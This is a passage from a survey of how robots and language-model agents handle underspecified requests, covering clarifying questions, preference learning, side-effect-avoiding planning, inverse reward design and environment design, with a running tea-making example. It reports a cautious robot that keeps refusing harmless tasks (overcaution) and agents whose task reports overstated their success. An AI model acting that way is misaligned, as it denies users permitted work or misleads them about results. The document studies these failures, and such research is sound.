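The scores are there because counting votes works badly. Depending on the model and its settings, all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the requests, which makes the model look certain most of the time. Without a reasoning step, Gemma 4 unanimously called 199 of the household test requests clear, but 38 of them weren't. A robot that trusted a unanimous vote would have acted on all 38 without asking the user. Unanimous votes were more reliable in two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, where all 42 of the same model's unanimous "clear" votes were right.

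Derner tested the method in November 2026 on Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the average loss per request.

| Method | Household requests | Factory cell and delivery robot | Smart-home navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal set based on ten votes | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
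| Prompt that asks for a response | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe requests, but it also carried out only 72% of the clear household requests, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. It beat both prompts on average in every setting, but it needs 11 answers from the model for each decision, while each prompt needs one. Outside the household requests CATWAY was fitted to, a conformal set did about as well.

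These decisions were about written requests, and no robot acted on them. Derner also defined the candidate methods after seeing some test results, although the final choice among them used only the calibration data.

The follow-up test is the least realistic part because the robot always asks "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" and a scripted person supplies the missing detail. Open questions fail because a real user who has never thought about stale leaves would probably just repeat that they want tea. A robot using CATWAY can recognize that it should ask, but it still has to work out what to ask about, which the query ranking in goal alignment is meant to do.

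### When none of the robot's options is right

The right action may also be missing from the robot's options. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address this by adding "none of the above" to the options. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A language model compares the descriptions with the request, and the robot uses conformal prediction to choose which options to keep.

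If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one option is left, it asks the user which one they want. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls, and a small additional model learns from the correction.

Language models tended to overlook the last two cases. In one example, the user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every movement the robot has generated uses the right-hand hole. A model that simply picks the best match chooses one of them and ignores the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then score the options separately for each one:

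P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | request).

Suppose the kitchen robot has generated only plans that use the stale jar, and the model assigns a 60% chance that the user wants fresh leaves. "None of the above" then gets about 60% of the probability and the stale jar about 40%, which is a reason for the robot to stop. The method works only if the model includes fresh leaves among the possible meanings of the request.

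They tested this on a simulated task and on a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes. In the cup task, an earlier method without calibration improved the arm's success rate by 45 percentage points on clear requests but only 15 on ambiguous ones. Clarifying questions added 15 points on ambiguous requests. Asking the model to reason step by step made it classify almost all requests as ambiguous, and in some set-ups the robot asked a question nearly every time.

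The robot also needed little physical help. People controlled the arm for about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened whenever they chose. That comparison counts a whole question and answer as one step, which favors a robot that asks questions. The test set for each task had only 40 cases, half of them ambiguous, and the ambiguity always involved a choice between two visible places. Ambiguity about leaf quality would be harder to handle, because the robot's predicted images of two pots of tea might look the same.

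### What language models do with the answers

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could uncover missing goals by asking the user. They made 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains. In each problem, they hid one to five of the user's goals and gave the user two to four false beliefs about the starting state. They gave the model the remaining goals, the true problem, the user's mistaken version of it, and the plan the user had in mind, which worked only in the mistaken version. The model then had to name all the user's goals.

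None of the four open models (24 to 70 billion parameters) asked a question unprompted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompt told them to name the goals, and replying with a question would have meant ignoring that instruction.

In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told three of the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which had a list of the user's goals, played the user. The table gives the share of completed problems in which a model named every goal and added no others.

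| Domain | Gemma, without and with answers | Qwen, without and with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 19% → 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 24% → 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 39% → 31% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 12% → 11% |

Answers helped Gemma a lot in Blocksworld but hardly anywhere else, and they made Qwen worse in four of the five domains. The contrast was the same with a second wording of the prompt, with Gemma rising from 11% to 47% in Blocksworld and Qwen falling from 43% to 32% in Rovers.

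Qwen's main problem in Rovers seems to have been adding goals the user didn't have. After the answers, the share of its responses with at least one invented goal rose from 5% to 34%, while the share of hidden goals it found fell only from 75% to 70%. A tea robot with this problem might learn about the fresh leaves but also wrongly decide that the user needs the ladder next to the cupboard.

The simulated user makes both the gains and the losses hard to interpret. It often listed the goals outright, so some of Gemma's gain may come from copying them rather than working them out. At other times it misled the questioner, for instance by claiming that the incomplete list of goals in the problem file was exhaustive, so some of Qwen's loss may come from relying on those answers. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't count how often the simulated user did either.

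### Questions about the wrong thing

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how seldom newer and larger models ask users questions, and what they ask about. It tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks such as planning a trip or hiring a freelancer on a website. A language model played 44 different users, who described each task in their own words and sometimes left requirements out. The tested model could ask up to five questions per task.

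The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs. Only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out. On average, the agents completed 68.9% of the original tasks, and 44.1% when simulated users made the requests.

Better questions would have recovered only part of this loss. Of the runs that scored lower than the original request, 17% did so solely because the user never mentioned a requirement. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user had mentioned and still got something wrong. Omissions alone explained 23% of the lower-scoring runs among simulated users aged 65 and over, compared with 6% among simulated experts. If real users are similar, questions would be most useful to the people most likely to have an assistive robot.

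Li, Cao and colleagues also forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Completion on the reworded tasks barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. On website actions with the original wording, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't part of the task, and the scoring counted the result as a failure if the agent followed them. With a real user, some of those constraints might have been unstated requirements that the question revealed.

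### Showing the plan before carrying it out

A robot that doesn't know what to ask can show the user what it is about to do, so the user only has to spot a problem. Some of the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench*, for example, asked to see a draft before the agent sent anything.

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a design for this kind of approval. The user describes a task, such as a trip to San Francisco, and the system breaks it into goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. The user can edit the goals and must confirm them before several AI agents start work. To avoid overwhelming the user, the screen shows only the top-level goals at first. The user can open more detailed goals, and the assignment of work to agents stays hidden unless the user looks for it.

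A summary like this can leave out the detail that matters. For the tea robot, the top-level goals might be "get the leaves" and "make the tea". Both the stale-leaf plan and the fresh-leaf plan fit that description, so the robot can't tell from the user's approval which one they want. If the summary includes the step "take the jar at the bottom of the cupboard", the plans differ, but a user who believes that both jars are fresh will still approve it. Because the user judges the plan by what they think it will do, the robot has to describe the predicted result, for example "this will use the old leaves, and the fresh ones would take twice as much work".

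Zhou's system also checks each goal during the work and calculates how many of the conditions the results satisfy. This catches a flight that clashes with an evening show, but it misses any requirement that isn't on the list, so stale tea would meet every condition if freshness weren't listed. Zhou hasn't yet tested the design with users.

Reports after a task can be just as incomplete. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents failed 800 runs of website tasks for a simulated user. The user considered the task done in 56% of these runs after hearing the agent's report, but in only 27% after seeing what had actually changed on the site. Showing the tea drinker the opened jar would work better than announcing that the tea was ready, and showing it before adding the water would work better still.

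If the user objects to a plan, the robot also has to decide how long the objection applies. Sharma and colleagues' robot arm kept constraints, such as staying away from an object, for the rest of the task, but discarded a hint about the route once it reached the place the hint referred to. Neither rule determines whether an objection such as "not that jar" still applies the next morning.

### Learning from earlier choices

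AmbiK treats every request as the robot's first contact with the user, so the robot is always expected to ask a question on its preference items. A robot that has worked in the same kitchen for a month should need to ask less often.

Suppose a user who needs fresh leaves walks past the nearer, stale jar nine times out of ten, and a user who doesn't care does so one time in ten. If both kinds of user are equally likely at first, seeing the user walk past the stale jar once raises the chance that they need fresh leaves to 90%, and seeing it twice raises it to about 99%.

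*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) compares several ways of giving a language model this kind of evidence. In each test, several actions satisfy the request but only one suits the user. The paper's own method, CLIPR, asks a few questions at the start, turns the answers into written rules, and revises the rules if its choices start to go wrong. Other methods use 10 or 11 earlier situations and the user's choice in each. The table gives the share of correct decisions, averaged over four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

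| Evidence | Kitchen requests from AmbiK | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| Earlier choices, given as examples | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| Earlier choices, summarised as rules | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Conversation and later corrections (CLIPR) | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

On kitchen tasks, learning from the user's earlier choices worked nearly as well as talking to the user, but it was useless for fetching objects. In the fetching test, the user has a strict order of preference in each of ten categories, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. The robot learns from each choice only about the options on offer, so eleven examples can't reveal ten full rankings, whereas a user can state a ranking in one sentence.

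The users in these tests were artificial, with fixed, consistent preferences that Hyk and Saisubramanian wrote. The researchers also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. In familiar kinds of situation, CLIPR made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that kept the conversation without turning it into rules. In new kinds of situation, the two methods were about equal, at 87% and 85%.

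Rules can omit the circumstances in which someone stated a preference. In one excerpt from that study, the agent asks how the user likes a drink with a meal, and the user says cold, always. The resulting rule is "Always serve drinks cold", which would have a robot serve hot tea cold too. The same user wanted no caffeine after 2 p.m., which became a rule against caffeine after lunch. Even so, 96.7% of participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, so having users read the rules may not be enough to catch such errors.

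A robot that learns by watching people can misjudge which options they had, a mistake that Freedman and colleagues studied. The robot would make that mistake here if a bag of flour had been hiding the stale jar. Preferences can also change, but CLIPR assumes that they don't.

Demonstrations can also mislead a robot, because people attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a user who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the mug away from the laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. A robot that treated every detail of the demonstration as deliberate might infer that the distance to people doesn't matter.

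Merker and colleagues use an existing method to sort the aspects of the task by how consistently the user handled them, and a language model to filter out the irrelevant ones. The robot then keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about people, and assumes that a nearby apple doesn't matter. Next, it shows the user two movements that differ mainly in their distance from the person, tells the user what to look at, and asks which is better.

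In simulation, this approach beat the standard way of choosing such comparisons by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, correcting the robot's beliefs improved what it learned, as did telling users what to look at, and doing both worked better than either alone. The robot still depends on the list of aspects it starts with. If the language model classes the age of the leaves as irrelevant to making tea, the robot won't ask about it.

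### Reading the state of the home

A robot that has just arrived hasn't seen the user's earlier choices, but it can see their results. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged their homes to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room that someone crosses every day, that person has probably been careful to walk around it. The robot simulates what the person would have done under different possible preferences, and favours the preferences that would have produced the room as it is now.

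In tests in small simulated worlds, the robot learned to avoid breaking things and also learned some positive preferences. For example, it inferred from a basket of apples that the person wanted apples collected. In the kitchen, a half-empty jar of fresh leaves on the top shelf and a full, dusty jar at the bottom would suggest that the household makes some effort to avoid the stale leaves.

The method fails when something other than the person's preferences explains the state of the home. In one of the simulated worlds, the vase stood where the person had no reason to go, so its survival wasn't evidence of whether they cared about it, and the robot didn't learn to protect it. The robot also has to know how actions change the home and roughly how long someone has been living there. Neglect can mislead it too. The stale leaves may still be in the cupboard because nobody has thrown them away,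 and a robot that assumed everything was left in place on purpose might conclude that someone wants them. A full jar of fresh leaves is also ambiguous, since the household may dislike that tea or may be saving it.

Evidence of this kind makes the robot more confident, so it asks fewer questions, but it may then skip one that it needed to ask. After watching the user walk past the stale jar twice, the robot is 99% sure that they want fresh leaves. Even on the day before the party, it now expects a penalty of only about 0.1 for opening the fresh jar, a tenth of the penalty for asking a question. It opens the jar without asking, and the guests get the stale tea.

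## Planning cautiously and rearranging the surroundings

Even after asking and observing, a robot may still be missing a requirement when it acts. It can plan in a way that limits the damage, or someone can rearrange the room beforehand to rule out the bad plan. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't penalize doing so. They sort earlier remedies into redesigning the robot's reward, restricting its actions, and keeping it close to some baseline.

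### Leaving everything else as it was

One cautious rule is to do what the user asked and otherwise leave the world alone. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, *The First Law of Robotics*, as an early example, in which the robot pursues the stated objective under hard constraints on what it may change. The list of constraints is usually incomplete. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, show how a classical planner can work without the list. They define a *side effect* as a change that the plan causes but that isn't part of the goal, and they look for a plan with as few side effects as possible.

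Suppose the robot has to carry tea to the study, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Going straight ahead would make the fluent `vase-intact` false, so the robot walks around the vase, although nobody mentioned it. Klassen and colleagues adapt the conversion that Keyder and Geffner use for soft goals. Their version gives a penalty of 1 for each changed fluent and none for the robot's own actions, so the length of the detour doesn't matter.

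The same rule leads the robot to make the wrong tea in the two-jar kitchen. The goal includes only `tea-made`, so every other change counts as a side effect.

| Plan | Side effects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stale-leaf plan | Water no longer hot, gripper no longer empty, stale jar in gripper | 3 |
| Fresh-leaf plan | Water no longer hot, gripper no longer empty, fresh jar in gripper, arm no longer lowered, arm raised, fresh leaves used | 6 |

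The robot chooses the stale leaves. A robot that could put the jar back and lower its arm would reduce the counts to one and two, but it would still choose the stale leaves. The last side effect in the table is the user's unstated requirement, so the rule penalizes the only plan that meets that requirement.

The vase is already as the user wants it before the robot sets out, but the pot of tea doesn't exist yet, so the robot has no earlier state of the tea to preserve.

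Counting changes is also a poor way to measure harm. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan caused 17 side effects and the plan with the fewest caused 13, but both blocked all three of the animals' goals. In a floor-painting problem, cutting the side effects from six to two blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

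They therefore propose a second rule, which minimises the number of goals that other agents can no longer reach once the robot has finished. Under this rule, the truck blocked only one of the animals' goals. Planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second, because the planner has to look for a way to achieve each of those goals as well as its own.

This rule can prevent bad tea in one situation. Suppose the goals to preserve include a pot brewed from fresh leaves, and the kettle holds only enough hot water for one pot. Brewing the stale leaves would put that goal out of reach, while the fresh-leaf plan would achieve it. But if the robot could boil more water, it could still brew the fresh leaves later, so the rule would give it no reason to avoid serving the user stale tea first.

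Both rules depend only on the final state of the world and assume that nobody else acts in the meantime. In a busy kitchen, a robot trying to keep everything in its original place might put back a cup that someone had just taken out. Both rules can also protect only what the planning model represents with fluents. Klassen and colleagues point out that people usually write planning models by hand for one task and leave out the facts that would reveal side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete objectives may become an important issue for future planners of this kind.

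More recent work has widened the definition of a side effect. Mechergui and Sreedharan list studies from 2023 on side effects that depend on the history of events, and on *epistemic* side effects, which concern what people know. For example, a robot that moves the fresh jar without telling anyone may do no physical harm but leave the household with a false belief about where the jar is.

### Asking which changes are allowed

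A robot that won't change anything the user hasn't mentioned may have to take long detours. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that can ask for permission. It divides the features of the world into those it may change (free), those it may not (locked), and those it is unsure about (unknown). The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user frees them, so it is safe from the start, and it asks questions to find a more efficient plan.

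In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and in some cases moving a box. The robot first works out the best plan for each possible combination of permissions. Another box and another door aren't part of any of these plans, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

It then chooses its question by *regret*, which is how much worse a question turns out than the best one it could have asked. For each question, it finds the largest regret that any combination of the user's wishes could cause, and it asks the question whose largest regret is smallest.

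Suppose the tea robot can reach the study by a safe route at a cost of 10, by crossing a carpet at a cost of 4, or by opening a door at a cost of 7. It doesn't know whether the user minds it crossing the carpet or opening the door, and it is allowed to ask about only one of them.

| Does the user allow a dirty carpet? | Does the user allow an open door? | Cost after asking about the carpet | Cost after asking about the door |
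|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 7 |
| No | No | 10 | 10 |

The robot asks about the carpet because the resulting loss is at most 3, which occurs when the user minds the carpet but not the door. Asking about the door can lead to a loss of 6, when the user minds the door but not the carpet.

A simpler pessimistic method would compare the worst final costs. The robot could end up with a cost of 10 after either question, so that comparison wouldn't help it choose between them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) compared the two kinds of pessimism when a system is uncertain about the reward function. Policies that minimised the largest regret had much lower actual regret than policies that maximised the worst-case value, but they took significantly longer to compute.

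Regret doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. If the user had a 1% chance of allowing a dirty carpet and a 90% chance of allowing an open door, asking about the carpet would save 0.06 on average and asking about the door would save 2.7, but the robot would still ask about the carpet. A robot with reliable probabilities should use them instead of regret, but one that has just arrived in a home may not have any.

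Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms of 6 by 6 squares, each with ten carpets placed at random. The robot could ask one question covering several carpets. The method matched the questions from an exhaustive search in less time. A greedy shortcut often did as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets, and it also did well when the robot could ask about nearly all. The full method's advantage was largest when ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

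Permissions can also come with conditions, such as allowing the robot to open a door if it closes the door afterwards. In a variation that included such permissions, the robot asked about the carpet rather than whether it could leave the door open, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

The main practical obstacle is the number of plans to compute, which can double with each relevant feature. This is also why the method failed on the grid problems from Mechergui and Sreedharan.

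The stale-leaf plan leaves `fresh-leaves-used` false, as it was at the start, so the robot has no change to ask about. A modeller could add fluents recording that each jar is sealed, but every plan would then break a seal, and the robot would have no safe plan to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses that case by looking for the fewest questions, on average, that either reveal a safe plan or prove that none exists. But a user who answers yes to "may I open the bottom jar?" may still not want to drink tea made from what is in it.

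### Treating the reward as evidence about one setting

The methods so far take the stated objective as given and restrict how the robot pursues it. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the objective as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward function with a particular setting in mind, so the function is good evidence of what they want there and weaker evidence anywhere else. In the original example, the designer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths, without considering that the robot might come across lava.

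The robot asks how likely the designer would have been to write the stated reward r̃ if their true reward were r:

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β · V_r(π_r̃)).

Here π_r̃ is the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the setting the designer had in mind, V_r is the value of that behaviour under the true reward, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The robot uses this formula to find a range of plausible true rewards. In the cautious version, it then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case score across a sample of those rewards. Unlike a quantilizer, which limits how hard it optimises, this robot optimises fully but prepares for the worst plausible reward.

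Suppose a designer wrote a reward for a kitchen that contained one blue jar of tea. The robot earns 10 points for making tea and loses 1 for each step. It then moves to a kitchen where the blue jar is five steps away and an unfamiliar grey jar is one step away. Under the stated reward, using the grey jar scores 9 and using the blue jar scores 5.

No plan in the first kitchen could have used the grey jar, so the designer would have been just as likely to write this reward whether they loved or hated the grey leaves. The reward is therefore not evidence for either. The robot considers three possibilities.

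| Choice | Grey leaves are 2 points better | Grey leaves are the same | Grey leaves are 20 points worse | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey jar | 11 | 9 | −11 | −11 |
| Blue jar | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No tea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot fetches the blue jar. This saves 16 points if the grey leaves are terrible and wastes 4 or 6 if they are fine.

If the blue jar is empty, the cautious robot makes no tea. A robot that gave the three possibilities equal weight would give the grey jar an average score of 3 and use it. The cautious robot would refuse even if the grey leaves were almost certainly fine, as long as its sample included one reward that made them terrible. If the household had switched to the grey jar permanently, the cautious robot would refuse every morning until someone told it that the new tea was acceptable.

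Refusing would be sensible if the grey jar might contain something poisonous, but a robot that only risks making a disappointing drink would be much less useful if it regularly refused. How cautious the robot should be depends on how bad the worst case is. The robot has to assume how bad that is, because the stated reward gives no information about it.

The method also requires the robot to know which setting the user had in mind. In the original tea story, the stale leaves were in the cupboard all along. If the robot assumes that the user was thinking of the real kitchen, where the request leads to stale tea, it will infer that the user is content with stale tea. It treats the stale jar as unfamiliar only if it knows that the user pictured a kitchen without one.

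Mechergui and Sreedharan have a more basic objection. Inverse reward design looks for one reward function that suits both the imagined setting and the real one, but their example with the two switches shows that such a function may not exist.

### Changing the room instead of the plan

People already rearrange workplaces to suit robots. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes how Amazon improved the performance of its warehouse robots by changing the layout, covering skylights to reduce glare, and turning air-conditioning units to blow sideways. The paper proposes similarly modest changes to prevent side effects. For example, a household could roll up the rug before the robot moves the box.

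Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026), in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, automate the choice of changes to the surroundings. An earlier version, *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024), gives an example set in a greenhouse. A person asks a robot to water some plants under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering pail and not knowing that it can use a hose. The robot sprays the plants with the hose and hits the lamps, which shatter and start a fire.

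*Goal state divergence* is the set of fluents on which the user's expected end state, Sᴴ, and the robot's actual end state, Sᴿ, disagree. In set notation, it is the symmetric difference

Sᴴ Δ Sᴿ,

which contains every fluent that is true in one state but not in the other.

In the kitchen example, we can add a fluent `stale-jar-present` and consider a user who doesn't know that the stale jar exists. The user expects the robot to raise its arm and use the fresh jar. If the robot brews the stale leaves instead, the actual and expected end states differ in six fluents: two for the arm, two for the jar in the gripper, one for the leaves and one for the presence of the stale jar. If it brews the fresh leaves, they differ only in `stale-jar-present`.

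A designer may not know which plan the user has in mind or which one the robot will pick. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest possible divergence between a plan from the user's model and one from the robot's. They combine both models in a single planning problem, where the planner completes a plan in the user's copy of the world, then one in the robot's copy, and then compares the two copies fluent by fluent. Heavily penalizing disagreements produces the pair of plans with the smallest divergence, and heavily penalizing agreements produces the pair with the largest.

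### Finding the smallest set of changes

The search first allows only one change. The planner looks for a change that would make the smallest divergence zero, and then the algorithm checks whether the largest divergence is within a limit set by the designer. If it isn't, the algorithm rules out that change and tries another. When it has tried every option, it allows two changes, then three, and so on. If any set of changes meets both conditions, a complete planner will eventually find one with the fewest changes.

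A change can affect the robot's starting state or the user's beliefs about it. With a limit of zero, the kitchen search goes as follows.

| Change | Smallest divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 |
| Move the stale jar further away | 1 | 6 |
| Tell the user about the stale jar | 0 | 5 |
| Throw the stale jar away | 0 | 0 |

Telling the user passes the first check because the user and the robot might now have the same plan in mind, but it fails the second because they might still have different plans. Throwing the jar away leaves only one plan in either model, and that plan makes good tea.

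Moving the jar doesn't change these figures, even if it lowers the cost of using the fresh leaves, because the calculation includes every valid plan, regardless of cost. Likewise, putting the greenhouse pail near the robot and the hose far away would probably get the plants watered safely, but a plan that uses the hose would still exist. By this measure, only removing the hose or making it inaccessible rules out its use. The thesis behind this work, Sikes (2025), *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, points out that the calculation even includes plans in which the robot walks in ten circles before watering the flowers.

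An appendix to the thesis describes a narrower calculation that considers only optimal plans. With this version, moving a jar or a hose could be enough, and the household could keep things it might need, such as old tea leaves for staining paper. Sikes gives the theory but reports no tests.

The measure also gives every fluent the same weight, which Sikes acknowledges as a limitation. A different user might believe that both jars are fresh and expect the robot to use the bottom one. If it does, the tea is bad, but the end states differ only in whether the robot used fresh leaves. If it uses the top jar, the tea is as good as the user expected, but the divergence is larger because the end states differ in four fluents for the arm and the gripper.

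### What the benchmarks measured

Sikes tested the search on five problems from each of five planning-competition domains, with 38 to 95 fluents per problem. The robot's model was the original problem, and the user's model was the same problem with five random facts deleted from the starting state. Each problem had five random variations. The table averages the reported times over the problems in each domain. The alternative was a program that went through the possible changes without using a planner to suggest them.

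| Domain | Search using a planner | Going through the possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 95 seconds | 415 seconds |
| Depot | 76 seconds | 396 seconds |
| Elevator | 4 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Logistics | 32 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Zenotravel | 7 seconds | 30 seconds |

The planner made the search more than four times as fast in every domain except Logistics, where it was about 1.5 times as fast. The search times are manageable for work a designer does once, before the robot starts.

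Sikes also reports perfect agreement between the user's and the robot's end states in all five domains, but the set-up guaranteed that this was possible, because five changes were always enough to undo the five deletions. Sikes had also rewritten the goals so that all plans for a problem ended in the same state. This excludes failures like the one in the greenhouse, where two plans met the same goal but only one burned the greenhouse down. The results are good evidence of the search's speed but little evidence of how many unpleasant surprises it would prevent.

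A smaller test in the Elevator domain used less convenient changes, which added facts as well as removing them. Divergence fell as the budget rose from one change to five, but Sikes mentions only one problem in which both the smallest and largest divergence reached zero. None of the tests involved real users or physical rooms.

### What each method has to know

The four methods put the burden in different places.

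| Method | What someone has to supply beforehand | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving other facts alone | A fluent for everything worth protecting | Detours | The user wants something new, and wants it to be good |
| Minimax-regret querying | A list of free, locked and unknown features | Questions and computing time | The bad plan changes nothing that the user would forbid |
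| Inverse reward design | The setting the designer had in mind | Detours and refusals | The designer had overlooked something in that setting |
| Environment design | The user's beliefs about the robot, and permission to alter the room | Losing things that may be useful | The room changes again |

Environment design needs the most information about the user, since it depends on an accurate model of their beliefs. Sikes and colleagues argue that a designer can often get one in structured settings. For example, people who have worked with an earlier version of a robot will probably expect the new one to behave the same way. Several users may also share beliefs, so the designer can reuse one model for all of them.

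Someone who already knows that the stale leaves are the problem can throw them out without an algorithm. The search is more useful in a greenhouse or a warehouse, where there are too many combinations of tools and tasks to check by hand. The surroundings in a home also keep changing. If a guest leaves an old tin of tea at the bottom of the cupboard the next week, the cheapest plan makes stale tea again. A robot using inverse reward design would avoid the tin if its model distinguished it from the familiar jar.
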